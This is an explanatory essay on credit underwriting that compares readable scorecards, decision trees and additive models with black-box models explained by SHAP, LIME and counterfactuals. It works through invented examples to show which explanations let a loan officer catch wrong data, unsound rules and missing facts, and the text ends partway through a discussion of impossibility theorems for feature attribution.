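# Interpretable and Black-Box Models in Credit Underwriting: What Explanation Gives a Decision-Maker Control

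## How a lender decides, and what control over the decision means

Credit underwriting means judging whether an applicant is likely to repay a loan and deciding what terms to offer. Lenders have used statistical models for part of this work for decades. A model compares the applicant with past borrowers and produces a score, which the lender turns into a recommendation to approve or refuse. A loan officer often reviews the recommendation and may override it. Some models are short enough for the officer to read. Others combine so much data in such complex ways that nobody can follow the calculation, so a separate method has to provide some explanation of the score. One hope is that these explanations let the officer catch the model's mistakes, but whether they do depends on the mistake and on what the officer can see.

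### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank gathers data from her application, its own records if she is already a customer, and her credit report, which a credit bureau compiles from what other lenders send it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, publishes an examiners' manual on credit cards. Its chapter *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) lists the items that lenders commonly use, including how she has repaid earlier debts, how much she owes now, how long she has used credit, whether she has been seeking more of it, and how long she has held her job and lived at her address. Each item that a model uses is called a feature.

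The model uses the features to estimate how likely she is to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Its developers built it beforehand from the bank's or a credit bureau's records. According to the FDIC, the sample normally includes at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly, and about 750 rejected applicants, whose repayment the developers have to infer because nobody lent to them. The model's score only ranks her against other people. To turn the score into a probability, the bank checks how often accounts with that score went bad. It has to keep checking and correct its chart if, for example, the chart predicts one bad account in 20 at some score but the bank is seeing five in 20.

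The bank then compares the score with a cut-off, below which it does not lend. Choosing the cut-off is a business decision, since a lower one brings in more revenue and more losses. According to one of the *AI FAQS* from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, many lenders also sort applicants into tiers by probability of default and charge the riskier tiers more. Some banks set a band of scores around the cut-off and have a person review every application inside it. Suppose the cut-off is 620 and the band runs from 600 to 640. If our applicant scores 612, her file goes to a reviewer with a recommendation to refuse.

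A reviewer who departs from the system's recommendation makes an override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a high-side override as refusing an applicant the system would accept, and a low-side override as approving one whose score falls below the cut-off. Lenders limit both. Loan officers approve loans within set limits and refer the rest to management, according to the US occupational database O*NET OnLine. The FDIC expects banks to use considerable caution in overriding a scoring system that predicts losses well, because a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. In mortgage lending, however, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston calls "override" a misnomer, since the score was not designed to decide an application alone.

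### The reviewer, and the other people who want explanations

The reviewer is the person at the lender who judges a single application with the model's output in view. In the United States this is typically a loan officer, one of about 283,000 described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook entry *Loan Officers*. Most have a bachelor's degree, usually in a field such as business or finance, and train on the job. They can read a company's accounts, but the entry mentions no training in statistical modelling. At most firms, underwriting software produces a recommendation, which the officer weighs alongside the applicant's finances before making the final decision. Software alone may decide simple consumer loans, while some small banks and credit unions don't use it.

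*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes why other people want explanations of the same model. A developer wants to know whether the model has learned an irrelevant pattern, like the image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A supervisor looks for patterns across thousands of cases that might point to discrimination. An applicant who has been refused wants to know whether to contest the decision and what to change before she applies again. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) observes in *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* that a short summary of her own case helps her more with this than a full account of the system.

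The reviewer has to decide whether this recommendation, about this person, should stand. An explanation written for the applicant, by contrast, can treat the decision as settled and describe how to get a different one next time. The reviewer's job is easily overlooked. Another of FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* lists executives, legal and risk teams, regulators, customers and investors among those who need information about an underwriting model, but leaves out the loan officer.

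### Readable models, unreadable models, and two levels of explanation

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. FinRegLab gives a small decision tree as an example. The tree first splits applications by loan size. For loans under $100,000, an applicant with fewer than five credit cards counts as low risk and anyone else as high risk. For larger loans, the dividing line is three cards. A reviewer can trace an application through the tree in seconds and see which detail, if different, would have changed the result. A scorecard, which adds up points for a few facts and compares the total with a cut-off, is readable in the same way.

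A black-box model is too large or tangled for that. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes the most complicated ones as using hundreds or thousands of features, some of which the learning algorithm has constructed from the raw data, and notes that a feature's effect may change in size or even direction from one applicant to another. Developers can instead constrain machine learning to produce a short model. A model with a simple mathematical form can still be hard to read. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* suggest that a linear regression with hundreds of features may be about as transparent as a conventional one. That may be true for a developer, but a model with hundreds of coefficients is a black box to a loan officer.

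A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all applicants, and a local explanation gives the reasons for one applicant's score. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on a Bank of England staff blog, illustrate both with a model of default trained on data from 6 million UK mortgages. For one borrower, the main driver might be the high price of the house. Averaging over thousands of borrowers, they found that their complex model and a simple linear one had very similar main drivers. But in the simple model predicted risk followed a straight line as the interest rate rose, whereas in the complex model the plotted points were scattered up and down. A reviewer could therefore know which features matter in general and still guess wrongly how the interest rate had affected a particular applicant's score.

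### What control requires

Control is a reviewer's ability to tell a wrong recommendation from a sound one, find what made it wrong, and change the decision for the better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. At a lender, causal power is mostly permission to override. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the case, the model, the available interventions and their consequences. Self-control covers acting independently and staying focused on the task, which is harder after many files. Fitting intentions means wanting to get the decision right. Some loan officers earn commission on the loans they originate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they have more reason to question a refusal than an approval. *Design Considerations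 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, says designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work might improve their intentions.

An explanation can contribute directly only to what a decision-maker can know. Even the best explanation gives no control to a loan officer whose bank forbids overrides.

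People easily mistake trust in a model for control over the decision. A reviewer may have good reason to trust a model that is usually right, yet be unable to tell which applications it gets wrong. Bauer and colleagues report a widely held assumption that people trust a system more readily when it gives reasons, but greater trust could also lead a reviewer to check less.

Explanations can make people more confident about challenging a credit decision while making them worse at judging whether it is correct. In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge whether an algorithm's credit decisions were correct. Participants who saw more of the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident about challenging its decisions but, on average, judged them less accurately. They were members of the public imagining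 themselves as the applicant, so the size of the effect may not carry over to loan officers.

A lender can also comply with the law without having control over the decision. Suppose a bank refuses someone credit and, as the law requires, tells her the reason, which is a debt collection account on her file. If the account belongs to a stranger with a similar name, the letter describes the model's calculation correctly, but the refusal is still a mistake.

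### Three ways a recommendation goes wrong

A recommendation is wrong when accurate data, a sound rule and the relevant facts would have put the applicant on the other side of the cut-off. Smaller errors may change the price of her loan but not whether she gets it. A default doesn't by itself show that the recommendation was wrong. If borrowers like our applicant truly have a 5% chance of default, about one in 20 will default, and lending to all 20 may still be sound business.

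A lender's rule may be sound but applied to wrong data. According to the FDIC, some card issuers have not reported their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and a scoring model may then substitute the highest balance the customer has ever owed. Suppose our applicant owes $1,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit and has never owed more than $1,250. She is using 20% of her limit, but the model calculates 80%, which lowers her score.

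To catch an error in an applicant's data, a reviewer needs the value the model used, its source, and something to compare it with, such as a card statement. A ranking of features by importance helps her choose what to check first, but it would show only that credit use counted heavily, not whether the figure for credit use was correct. The information for comparison may have to come from outside the bank. FinRegLab considers customers best able to detect erroneous data promptly, so calling the applicant could be more useful than improving the chart of feature importance.

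A model can draw a bad conclusion from correct data because it applies an **unsound rule**. In an example that Belton and colleagues built from a simplified decision tree, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 who was using 11% of his available credit, solely because debt collection accounts had been opened against him in the previous two years. A rule that is sound for one population can also be unsound for another. The FDIC warns banks against using models developed solely for prime borrowers to score subprime applicants, who have weak credit records. It also notes that a model built on data from good economic years may predict poorly in a recession.

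A reviewer would need to see the rule, or at least how the score moves when the feature changes, and she would need grounds for thinking the rule mistaken. The second requirement is harder to meet, because no document on file contains the right weight for a debt collection account. A rule may look absurd but rest on thousands of defaults, or look sensible but not hold for this group of borrowers. One officer sees too few loans to know, so she would do better with figures on how similar applicants have repaid. If she finds a bad rule, overriding it in one file corrects only that decision, and the rule will keep producing errors in other files until the developers change it.

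**The model may not use a relevant fact.** Sometimes the fact is in the data. In another of Belton and colleagues' cases, the tree refused the application without using income, although the applicant earned £280,000. This overlaps with the first case, where the tree also did not use a high income, but here the reviewer has to add something rather than discount it. In other cases, the lender could have collected the fact but did not. Dan Immergluck, a contributor to the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), pointed to scoring systems that leave out rent payment history, an omission that may disadvantage minority borrowers.

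Some knowledge about a borrower is hard to put into data, such as an impression from a site visit. Lenders call this soft information. An officer who visits a café might learn that roadworks outside the door explain last year's poor takings, and that the road is now open. More training data would not help a model with this, because none of it would contain the fact. Such knowledge enters the decision through an override.

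To catch this kind of error, the reviewer needs a plain list of what the model uses, so that she can tell what is missing. If an explanation shows only the features behind the score, she has to notice what is missing on her own. The list also helps her avoid counting something twice. If the café's accounts for the last three months show the recovery and the model uses them, the score already takes her good news into account. Prejudice can also pass for soft information. Immergluck cites a case in which a lender's overrides favoured non-minority applicants, and he wants lenders to monitor overrides closely for that reason.

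### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Over-reliance is following a model's recommendation when it is wrong. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, about half of the participants who saw a full list of the available data failed to challenge the refusal of the applicant earning £280,000, and those who saw how the algorithm worked failed to do so even more often. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting a sound recommendation, and the same reviewer can make both.

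A reviewer who catches most of a model's errors can still do worse than the model if she also rejects too many of its sound recommendations, a problem called under-reliance. Suppose the model is wrong on ten of 100 borderline files. A reviewer who always follows it gets 90 decisions right. A sceptical colleague who overrides 20 recommendations, including eight of the ten wrong ones, also overturns 12 sound ones and gets 86 right. When there are only two possible decisions and every mistake is equally harmful, overrides improve on the model only if more than half of them correct wrong recommendations. In lending, the mistakes are not equally harmful, since a bad approval can lose the sum lent, while a bad refusal loses the lender its interest and the applicant her loan. The share of overrides that must be correct therefore depends on whether the reviewer is overriding approvals or refusals.

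Lenders learn about these mistakes slowly and unevenly. The FDIC expects banks to track how overrides perform. Banks can do this for low-side overrides because they made the loans, and over enough such loans they can tell from repayments whether their reviewers were right. A high-side override leaves no loan to track, so a reviewer who wrongly turns away good applicants may never find out.

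## What a reviewer can do with a model built on a few known data points

A loan officer can redo a scorecard's entire calculation by hand. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, trace statistical credit scoring to 1941 and write that logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards, was the industry's default by the 1990s. Regulated retail lenders still use logistic regression, partly because each coefficient corresponds to a risk factor that an auditor can check.

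### Building a scorecard

Developers first cut each feature into bands. The share of a card limit in use, for example, might become "under 30%", "30% to 59%" and "60% or more". They then compare how common each band is among past borrowers who repaid and among those who defaulted. This comparison gives the band's weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of good borrowers in the band / share of bad borrowers in the band)

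Here ln is the natural logarithm. A weight of evidence of zero means average risk, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, and a negative weight means higher risk. Suppose 92% of good borrowers and 58% of bad borrowers had no debt-collection account. The weight for having none is ln(92/58), or 0.46. If 7% of good borrowers and 21% of bad borrowers had exactly one such account, the weight for having one is ln(7/21), or −1.10.

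Software can propose the bands, but people usually adjust them. In MathWorks' *case study for a credit scorecard analysis*, developers review every band the software draws and aim for weights that rise or fall steadily as the feature's value increases. A card that gave more points for using 50% of a credit limit than for using 20% would be hard to defend.

Next, a logistic regression combines the features. It estimates the logarithm of the odds that an applicant will repay:

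ln(odds) = a + b₁ × WoE₁ + b₂ × WoE₂ + …

WoE is the weight of evidence for the applicant's band on each feature, and the odds are the number of good borrowers for every bad one. Odds of 20 to 1 mean that one borrower in 21, or 4.8%, defaults. The regression usually shrinks the coefficients (b₁, b₂ and so on) to allow for overlap between features. For example, people with collection accounts have often missed payments too, so counting both features at full weight would count much of the same trouble twice.

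Finally, the developers turn log-odds into points. The documentation of Toad, a software library for scorecards, gives the usual formula:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

factor = points that double the odds / ln 2

The lender chooses what odds a given score stands for and how many points double those odds. If 600 points stand for odds of 20 to 1 and 40 points double the odds, the factor is 40/0.693, or 57.7, and the offset is 600 − 57.7 × ln(20), or about 427. A score of 640 then means odds of 40 to 1, and 560 means 10 to 1. The points for a band are the factor times the coefficient times the weight of evidence, plus a share of the constant terms. Developers often round the result to a whole number to make the score easier to use, according to *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025). With a coefficient of 1, the gap between having no collection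 account and having one is 57.7 × 1.56, or 90 points.

### One refusal, worked by hand

Here is an invented scorecard with an invented applicant. It uses the scale just described, and the bank lends at 600 points or more.

| Feature | Applicant's band | Points | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | None | 180 | 180 |
| Debt-collection accounts | One | 60 | 150 |
| Share of card limit in use | Under 30% (she uses 11%) | 130 | 130 |
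| Length of credit history | Over ten years | 100 | 100 |
| Income | Second-highest band | 100 | 120 |
| Total | | 570 | 680 |

At 570 points, her odds of repaying are about 11.9 to 1, a default risk of about 7.8%. The recommendation is to refuse.

A reviewer can add up the five numbers and see that the applicant is 30 points short. To find out what decided the case, she compares the points in each row with the maximum for that row. The applicant already has the maximum for missed payments, card use and credit history. A higher income would raise the applicant's score to 590 at most, which is still too low. Only the collection account could have changed the result by itself.

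The reviewer needs the whole scorecard for this, including the bands the applicant did not fall into. The applicant's points alone could mislead the reviewer. The 100 points for credit history look worse than the 130 for card use, but each is the highest possible score in its category.

The card has narrowed her check to one record in a credit file that may have dozens of entries. It doesn't show whether that record is accurate, but she can compare the name, date of birth and address on the collection account with those on the application, and call the applicant. If the account belongs to someone else, that row earns 150 points and the total becomes 660. The odds rise to about 57 to 1 and the default risk falls to about 1.7%. Once the bank corrects the record and scores the application again, the recommendation changes to approval without an override.

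If the collection account is genuine, the reviewer can still see from the card that an applicant with one such account can score at most 590, however good the rest of her file is. So the bank has in effect banned lending to these applicants, perhaps without meaning to, and the reviewer can raise this with the developers. Judging whether the ban is sensible requires data on how borrowers with collection accounts have repaid, which the card doesn't contain.

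The reviewer can also see which facts the card leaves out, including rent payments, savings and time in the current job. If the applicant has just moved from casual work to a permanent post, the reviewer knows that the score doesn't count this directly, although the applicant's income may partly reflect it. She can work out from the scale that, to justify an approval, the new job would have to make the odds of repayment about 1.7 times as good, lowering the default risk from 7.8% to 4.8%. She would have to judge whether a permanent post does that, or check the bank's records if it keeps them.

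### Trees, rule lists and additive models

Each extra level of questions in a decision tree can double its end points, so a tree four questions deep has up to 16 and a tree eight deep has up to 256. An officer can trace one application through the larger tree by answering at most eight questions, but she will struggle to say what the tree does in general or whether similar applicants get similar results.

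Even the traced path can include a factor that didn't affect the decision. In FinRegLab's small tree, the cutoff for the number of credit cards depends on the size of the loan. For a $50,000 loan to someone with two cards, the path includes both the loan size and the number of cards. But two cards is below both cutoffs, so the applicant would count as low risk whatever the loan size. An officer who read the whole path as the reason for the decision would wrongly include the loan size.

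Paths in real trees often contain unnecessary conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, used software to remove them from trees trained on public datasets. In trees six or eight levels deep built with one tool, an average of about 60% of a path's conditions were unnecessary on the worst dataset. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, they found a path of 19 conditions, at least 10 of which were unnecessary. They conclude that people shouldn't rely on reading such models unaided. That seems too strong for a tree with three or four questions. Their program also shortens a path in a fraction of a second, so a lender could show the officer the shortened version.

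A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years, using three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. An algorithm found the list by minimising the share of past cases the list got wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01 and 10,000 past cases, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 100 more cases.

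The order of the rules matters to anyone reading them. Take an invented list for a lender:

1. If the applicant has repaid an earlier loan from this bank, approve.
2. Otherwise, if she has a debt-collection account, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if she uses more than 80% of her card limit, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

If the second rule refuses an applicant, the collection account is only part of the reason. She also failed to qualify under the first rule, so an officer who finds an old loan in her maiden name can reverse the refusal without touching the collection account. If the officer instead finds that the collection account is an error, the officer has to check the later rules, because the third may still refuse the loan. This is easy with four rules, but the twentieth rule in a long list applies only when the 19 before it do not. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that working out whether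 any change to an application would alter the result is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long list, though existing software works well in practice.

Rudin also describes a type of model that can be long even though the reason for each refusal is short. The lender refuses a loan if any one of several combinations holds, such as a short credit history together with a past bad account. To justify the refusal, the lender has to show the applicant only one combination that fits her. But if that combination rests on an error, a reviewer has to know whether another one also applies before approving the loan.

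An additive model gives each feature its own contribution and sums them. A scorecard is an additive model whose contributions change in steps from one band to the next. An explainable boosting machine is more flexible and builds a detailed curve for each feature from many tiny decision trees. The reviewer looks up the applicant's value on each curve to find the contribution the model used, then adds the contributions. The model can also include terms for pairs of features, for instance if heavy card use is more worrying in a short credit history than in a long one. The reviewer has to read each pair term from a grid instead of a curve. Twenty features make 190 possible pairs, so a model with many pair terms soon becomes unreadable even though every part of it is visible.

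Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, sort these models by who can use the results. They judge that business and legal staff could probably read short trees and rule lists directly, and they place explainable boosting machines between those and models that only specialists understand. A loan officer is closer to the business staff than to the specialists. The sorting is the judgement of experienced practitioners, who did not test it on readers.

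How many parts a person can follow is uncertain. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can hold seven things in mind at once, give or take two. That limit is probably too strict for someone who has the card in front of her and can write down subtotals. At the other extreme, *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) starts from a loan-default model that is a single, fully visible equation but multiplies 42 features together, each raised to its own power. The paper cuts the model to seven features with almost no loss of predictive performance. Thirty-six people then saw four short versions of the model and of a fraud model, and between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. The 14 respondents with a background in finance or risk chose a rule written in words in 57% of assessments and a points-based form in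 29%. These were stated preferences, and nobody had to decide on a loan.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her argument has five premises:

1. When data consist of meaningful features, an interpretable model can usually predict about as well as a black box.
2. A post hoc explanation cannot match a black box completely, so it will sometimes be wrong.
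3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. It is hard to combine a black-box score with facts from outside the database.
5. Complicated models give people more opportunities to make mistakes and make faults harder to find.

The claim about prediction rests partly on what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, all the models that come close to the best accuracy on a dataset. Limited data often allows many such models. Rudin hypothesizes that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She supports this with a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO, in which an additive model won a prize and performed as well as the black boxes. However, Kanziga and colleagues cite a larger benchmark in which complex models did consistently better.

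Models in the Rashomon set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. Two careful teams could build two readable scorecards from the same records, and one might approve an applicant whom the other refuses. Rudin sees this choice of models as an advantage because an expert can pick the one that is easiest for them to interpret. But a reviewer who reads the reason on the chosen scorecard learns only why that scorecard refused the applicant. The reason is weaker evidence that the applicant would have defaulted, because an equally accurate scorecard might have approved them.

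Rudin writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", because if one matched the model everywhere, the lender could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the reviewer can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also reproduce the model's predictions while naming the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race and claimed that the score depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

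This is convincing where the explanation is a second model that imitates the first, which is how Rudin defines the term. It is less convincing for a statement such as "with $1,000 less debt, the model would have approved this loan", which the bank can check exactly by running the model again. Rudin objects to such statements mainly because there may be several of them, and the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant to make. That is a serious problem for advice to applicants, but it matters less to a reviewer, who wants to know which entry to check.

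Her example of an explanation that leaves out too much comes from image recognition. A map of the areas that a model used in a photograph of a husky looked almost the same whether it was meant to explain the answer "husky" or "flute". The map didn't show how the model used those areas. The equivalent in lending would be a chart showing that card use mattered, without giving the figure the model used or the direction of its effect.

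Rudin returns to COMPAS to discuss facts outside the database. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to add that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know it is missing. A readable model would let them see the omission. The invented scorecard supports her point, since the reviewer could see that it left out time in a job and could add it without counting it twice. But the reviewer also had to know how much a new fact must be worth, which depended on the link between points and odds. A black box with reliable predicted probabilities could provide that information as well.

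Her point about mistakes is partly arithmetic. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries. If people mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a model with five entries. But credit data mostly reach the lender electronically, and a single feature such as "missed payments" may summarise years of records, any of which could be wrong. A short scorecard gives a reviewer fewer figures to check, but it doesn't make the underlying file more accurate.

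Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder alternative would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. Neither rule settles what to do when the black box is somewhat more accurate. To weigh that extra accuracy against the errors reviewers might catch with a simpler model, a lender would need to know how many they catch.

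### Bad rules, coarse bands and missing facts

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) includes a scorecard fragment that anyone can read. It gives 0 points for a monthly income between 5,000 and 7,000 and 2 points when the income is missing, so an applicant earning 6,000 would score better by leaving the box empty. There may be a sound statistical reason, for instance if past borrowers with no recorded income repaid well. A loan officer can see the oddity but can't tell from the card whether it is a flaw.

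The seven-feature rule of Lumadjeng and colleagues oddly treats a high income as a sign of default. Six of its seven features, including interest received so far and time since the last payment, describe a loan that is already running, so a bank might use the rule to monitor existing loans but could not use it to judge a new applicant. A reviewer can discover these problems just by reading the rule critically, which is an advantage of readable models. But seeing the rule may also make people more likely to accept it, and in Belton and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw more of the algorithm's workings judged its decisions less accurately.

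Banding makes a scorecard simpler but discards information. On the invented scorecard, using 11% of a card limit earns the same 130 points as using 29%. If the next band earns 95, an applicant with 620 points who goes from 29% to 31% drops to 585, and the bank refuses her over a trivial difference. But the reviewer can see that she is just past the edge of the band and treat the case as borderline.

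Lumadjeng and colleagues measured an extreme form of this loss. They split each of the seven loan features at its median into a yes-or-no condition and gave points for each condition. Performance at identifying defaulters fell from 0.885 to 0.329, on a scale where guessing would score about 0.10 and a perfect model 1. They fixed the cuts at the median to isolate the effect of discarding the exact values. A working scorecard has several bands per feature, placed where the risk changes, so it should lose much less.

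An ordinary scorecard also loses context. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85% of a limit has the same weight of evidence in a clean fifteen-year credit file as in a two-year file with recent late payments. The regression adjusts how much card use counts overall, but makes the same adjustment for every borrower. In simulated data, Sudjianto and Burakov made the age of a file raise or lower the risk depending on card use, and the ordinary weight of evidence often missed the effect. Because they built the effect into the data, the simulation doesn't show how common such effects are among real borrowers. A reviewer who thinks heavy card use means something different in an old, clean file may be right, but she can't use the scorecard to check.

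Short lists of inputs work least well for people lenders know little about. Kanziga and colleagues note that many adults in East Africa have no credit bureau record or payslip, which leaves a scorecard with fewer facts to use. They add a black-box correction to a logistic scorecard and calculate how much of each prediction comes from each part. In survey data from four countries, the share of people for whom the correction supplied more than 30% of the prediction was 18 percentage points higher in rural than in urban areas, and 32 points higher among people with at most a primary education than among those with more schooling. The survey recorded who had a bank account, not who repaid a loan. Part of these gaps may also be arithmetical, because a correction of the same size makes up a larger share of the prediction when the scorecard's own predicted probability is low. If lenders' data showed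 the same pattern, the scores hardest for reviewers to interpret would be those of the applicants lenders know least about.

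## How black-box credit models are explained, and what the explanations leave out

Gradient-boosted trees, a common kind of black-box credit model, add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. They have no table of points for a reviewer to read, so the lender has to compute an explanation separately. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME divide the prediction among the features. Lenders can turn these attributions into the reason codes they send to refused applicants. Counterfactual explanations describe a slightly different application that the model would have approved.

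### SHAP

SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's prediction and the model's average prediction and assigns part of it to each of the applicant's features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the average predicted default risk is 5% and the model predicts 20% for our applicant, so SHAP has 15 percentage points to divide. It reveals her features one at a time and records how the prediction moves. If revealing her card use first takes the prediction from 5% to 9%, card use earns 4 points in that order. It might earn more if her short credit history were already known. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order:

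φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the group S comes before feature i. The second is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to the group.

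A credit model usually can't score an application with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with other people's values and averages the resulting predictions. The number of feature groups to evaluate doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software uses shortcuts. *midr* (2025), which describes a package for interpreting black-box models, mentions Kernel SHAP, which works for any model, and Tree SHAP, which works only for tree models.

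Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a proof that only one way of dividing a prediction among its features has three properties. The contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline. A missing feature gets a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its contribution doesn't fall. These are sensible requirements for dividing a total, but a reviewer usually wants to know what would happen to the prediction if one of the figures were wrong.

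### Two models with the same explanation

In this invented example, two models predict default risk from only card use and length of credit history. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%.

| Card use | Credit history | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 5% | 5% |
| High | Long | 5% | 20% |
| Low | Short | 5% | 20% |
| High | Short | 20% | 20% |

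Model A predicts a higher risk only if an applicant has both high card use and a short credit history, while model B does so if she has either. Our applicant has both, so both models put her risk at 20% and the bank refuses her.

To explain the refusal, the bank compares her with someone who has low card use and a long history, whose risk is 5%. High card use adds nothing in model A if it is counted before credit history and 15 percentage points if it is counted after, while in model B the order is reversed. The average is 7.5 points in both models, and the same calculation gives credit history 7.5 points in each. The reviewer therefore sees the same chart for both models, with a starting risk of 5%, 7.5 points for card use and 7.5 for credit history.

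Now she discovers that the card-use figure is wrong and the applicant's card use is low. With the corrected figure, model A's predicted risk falls to 5%, so the bank should approve the loan, but model B's stays at 20%. She can't tell from the chart which will happen. The chart may also lead her to subtract 7.5 from 20 and get 12.5%, which neither model ever predicts.

Subtraction does work when the model only adds up its features. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model, if the features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. That is why the reviewer with the scorecard could replace 60 points with 150 and get the right total.

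The charts would differ if the bank compared the applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose one applicant in five has high card use, one in five has a short history, and the two are unrelated. Model A's chart would start at 5.6% and add 7.2 points for each feature, while model B's would start at 10.4% and add 4.8. A statistician who knew the possible rules could work out which model was which, but a loan officer would still have no reason to expect 5% from model A and 20% from model B for an applicant with only one of the features.

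If the SHAP chart also showed the combined effect of the two features, it would distinguish these models. But a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, and larger combinations can matter too.

### Running the model again

The bank can settle the question by correcting the card-use figure and scoring the application again. This takes one run of the model and gives an exact answer, even if no one understands the calculation.

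The correction has to change every feature the error affected. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, limit and percentage in use as one block, because changing one without the others would create a record no applicant could have. A stranger's collection account in the applicant's file might both raise the number of accounts in collection and shorten the time since the last serious problem. If the reviewer corrects only the number of accounts, the score may barely move, and she may wrongly conclude that the error didn't matter. It is safer to correct the underlying record and let the software rebuild the features.

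She also has to suspect an error before she can correct it. An attribution could help her choose where to look, because a file may hold dozens of entries and she has time to check only a few. Even the misleading chart in the example directs her to card use and credit history.

Running the model again doesn't show whether its rule is sound. Model B will return 20% for anyone with a short history, whether or not such people default that often. The reviewer also can't test the effect of a missing fact this way, since a model that doesn't use rent payments has no input for them.

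### LIME

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one applicant. It makes many altered copies of her application, scores them with the black box, and gives more weight to the copies most like the original. It then fits a linear model to those scores and presents the coefficients as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee write the task as choosing the simple model g that minimises

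L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π gives the weights for closeness, L is the weighted error of g in imitating f, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The weights can determine LIME's result. With the penalty ignored and all four combinations of card use and history weighted equally, LIME gives each feature 7.5 points in both invented models, as SHAP did. If the copy with both features changed has almost no weight, LIME gives each feature 15 points in model A and zero in model B.

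Correcting card use alone lowers the risk by 15 points in model A and does not change it in model B, so the narrow setting answers the reviewer's question correctly. But she could easily misread model B's zeros as meaning that neither feature matters, when the two together are the whole reason for the refusal.

Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, so its results can lack the properties that SHAP guarantees. In the narrow version of model A, the two contributions add up to 30 points although the gap is only 15. This would be a flaw if the contributions were meant to divide the total, but it makes the answer right for a reviewer who has one figure to correct.

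Careless copying can also produce impossible applications, such as one with more overdue accounts than total accounts. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) adapts LIME to account for how features move together in home-equity credit data released by FICO. It also suggests using the explanations to find representative past borrowers for loan officers to consult. That could help them spot an unsound rule, because a past borrower's file shows whether the loan was repaid.

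### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in the two-model example is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, it explains each effect separately.

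Imagine someone who sees only the attribution and has to say whether the predicted risk rises or falls as this applicant's card use goes up. Call the guaranteed chance of a right answer when it rises the specificity, and the guaranteed chance when it falls the sensitivity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

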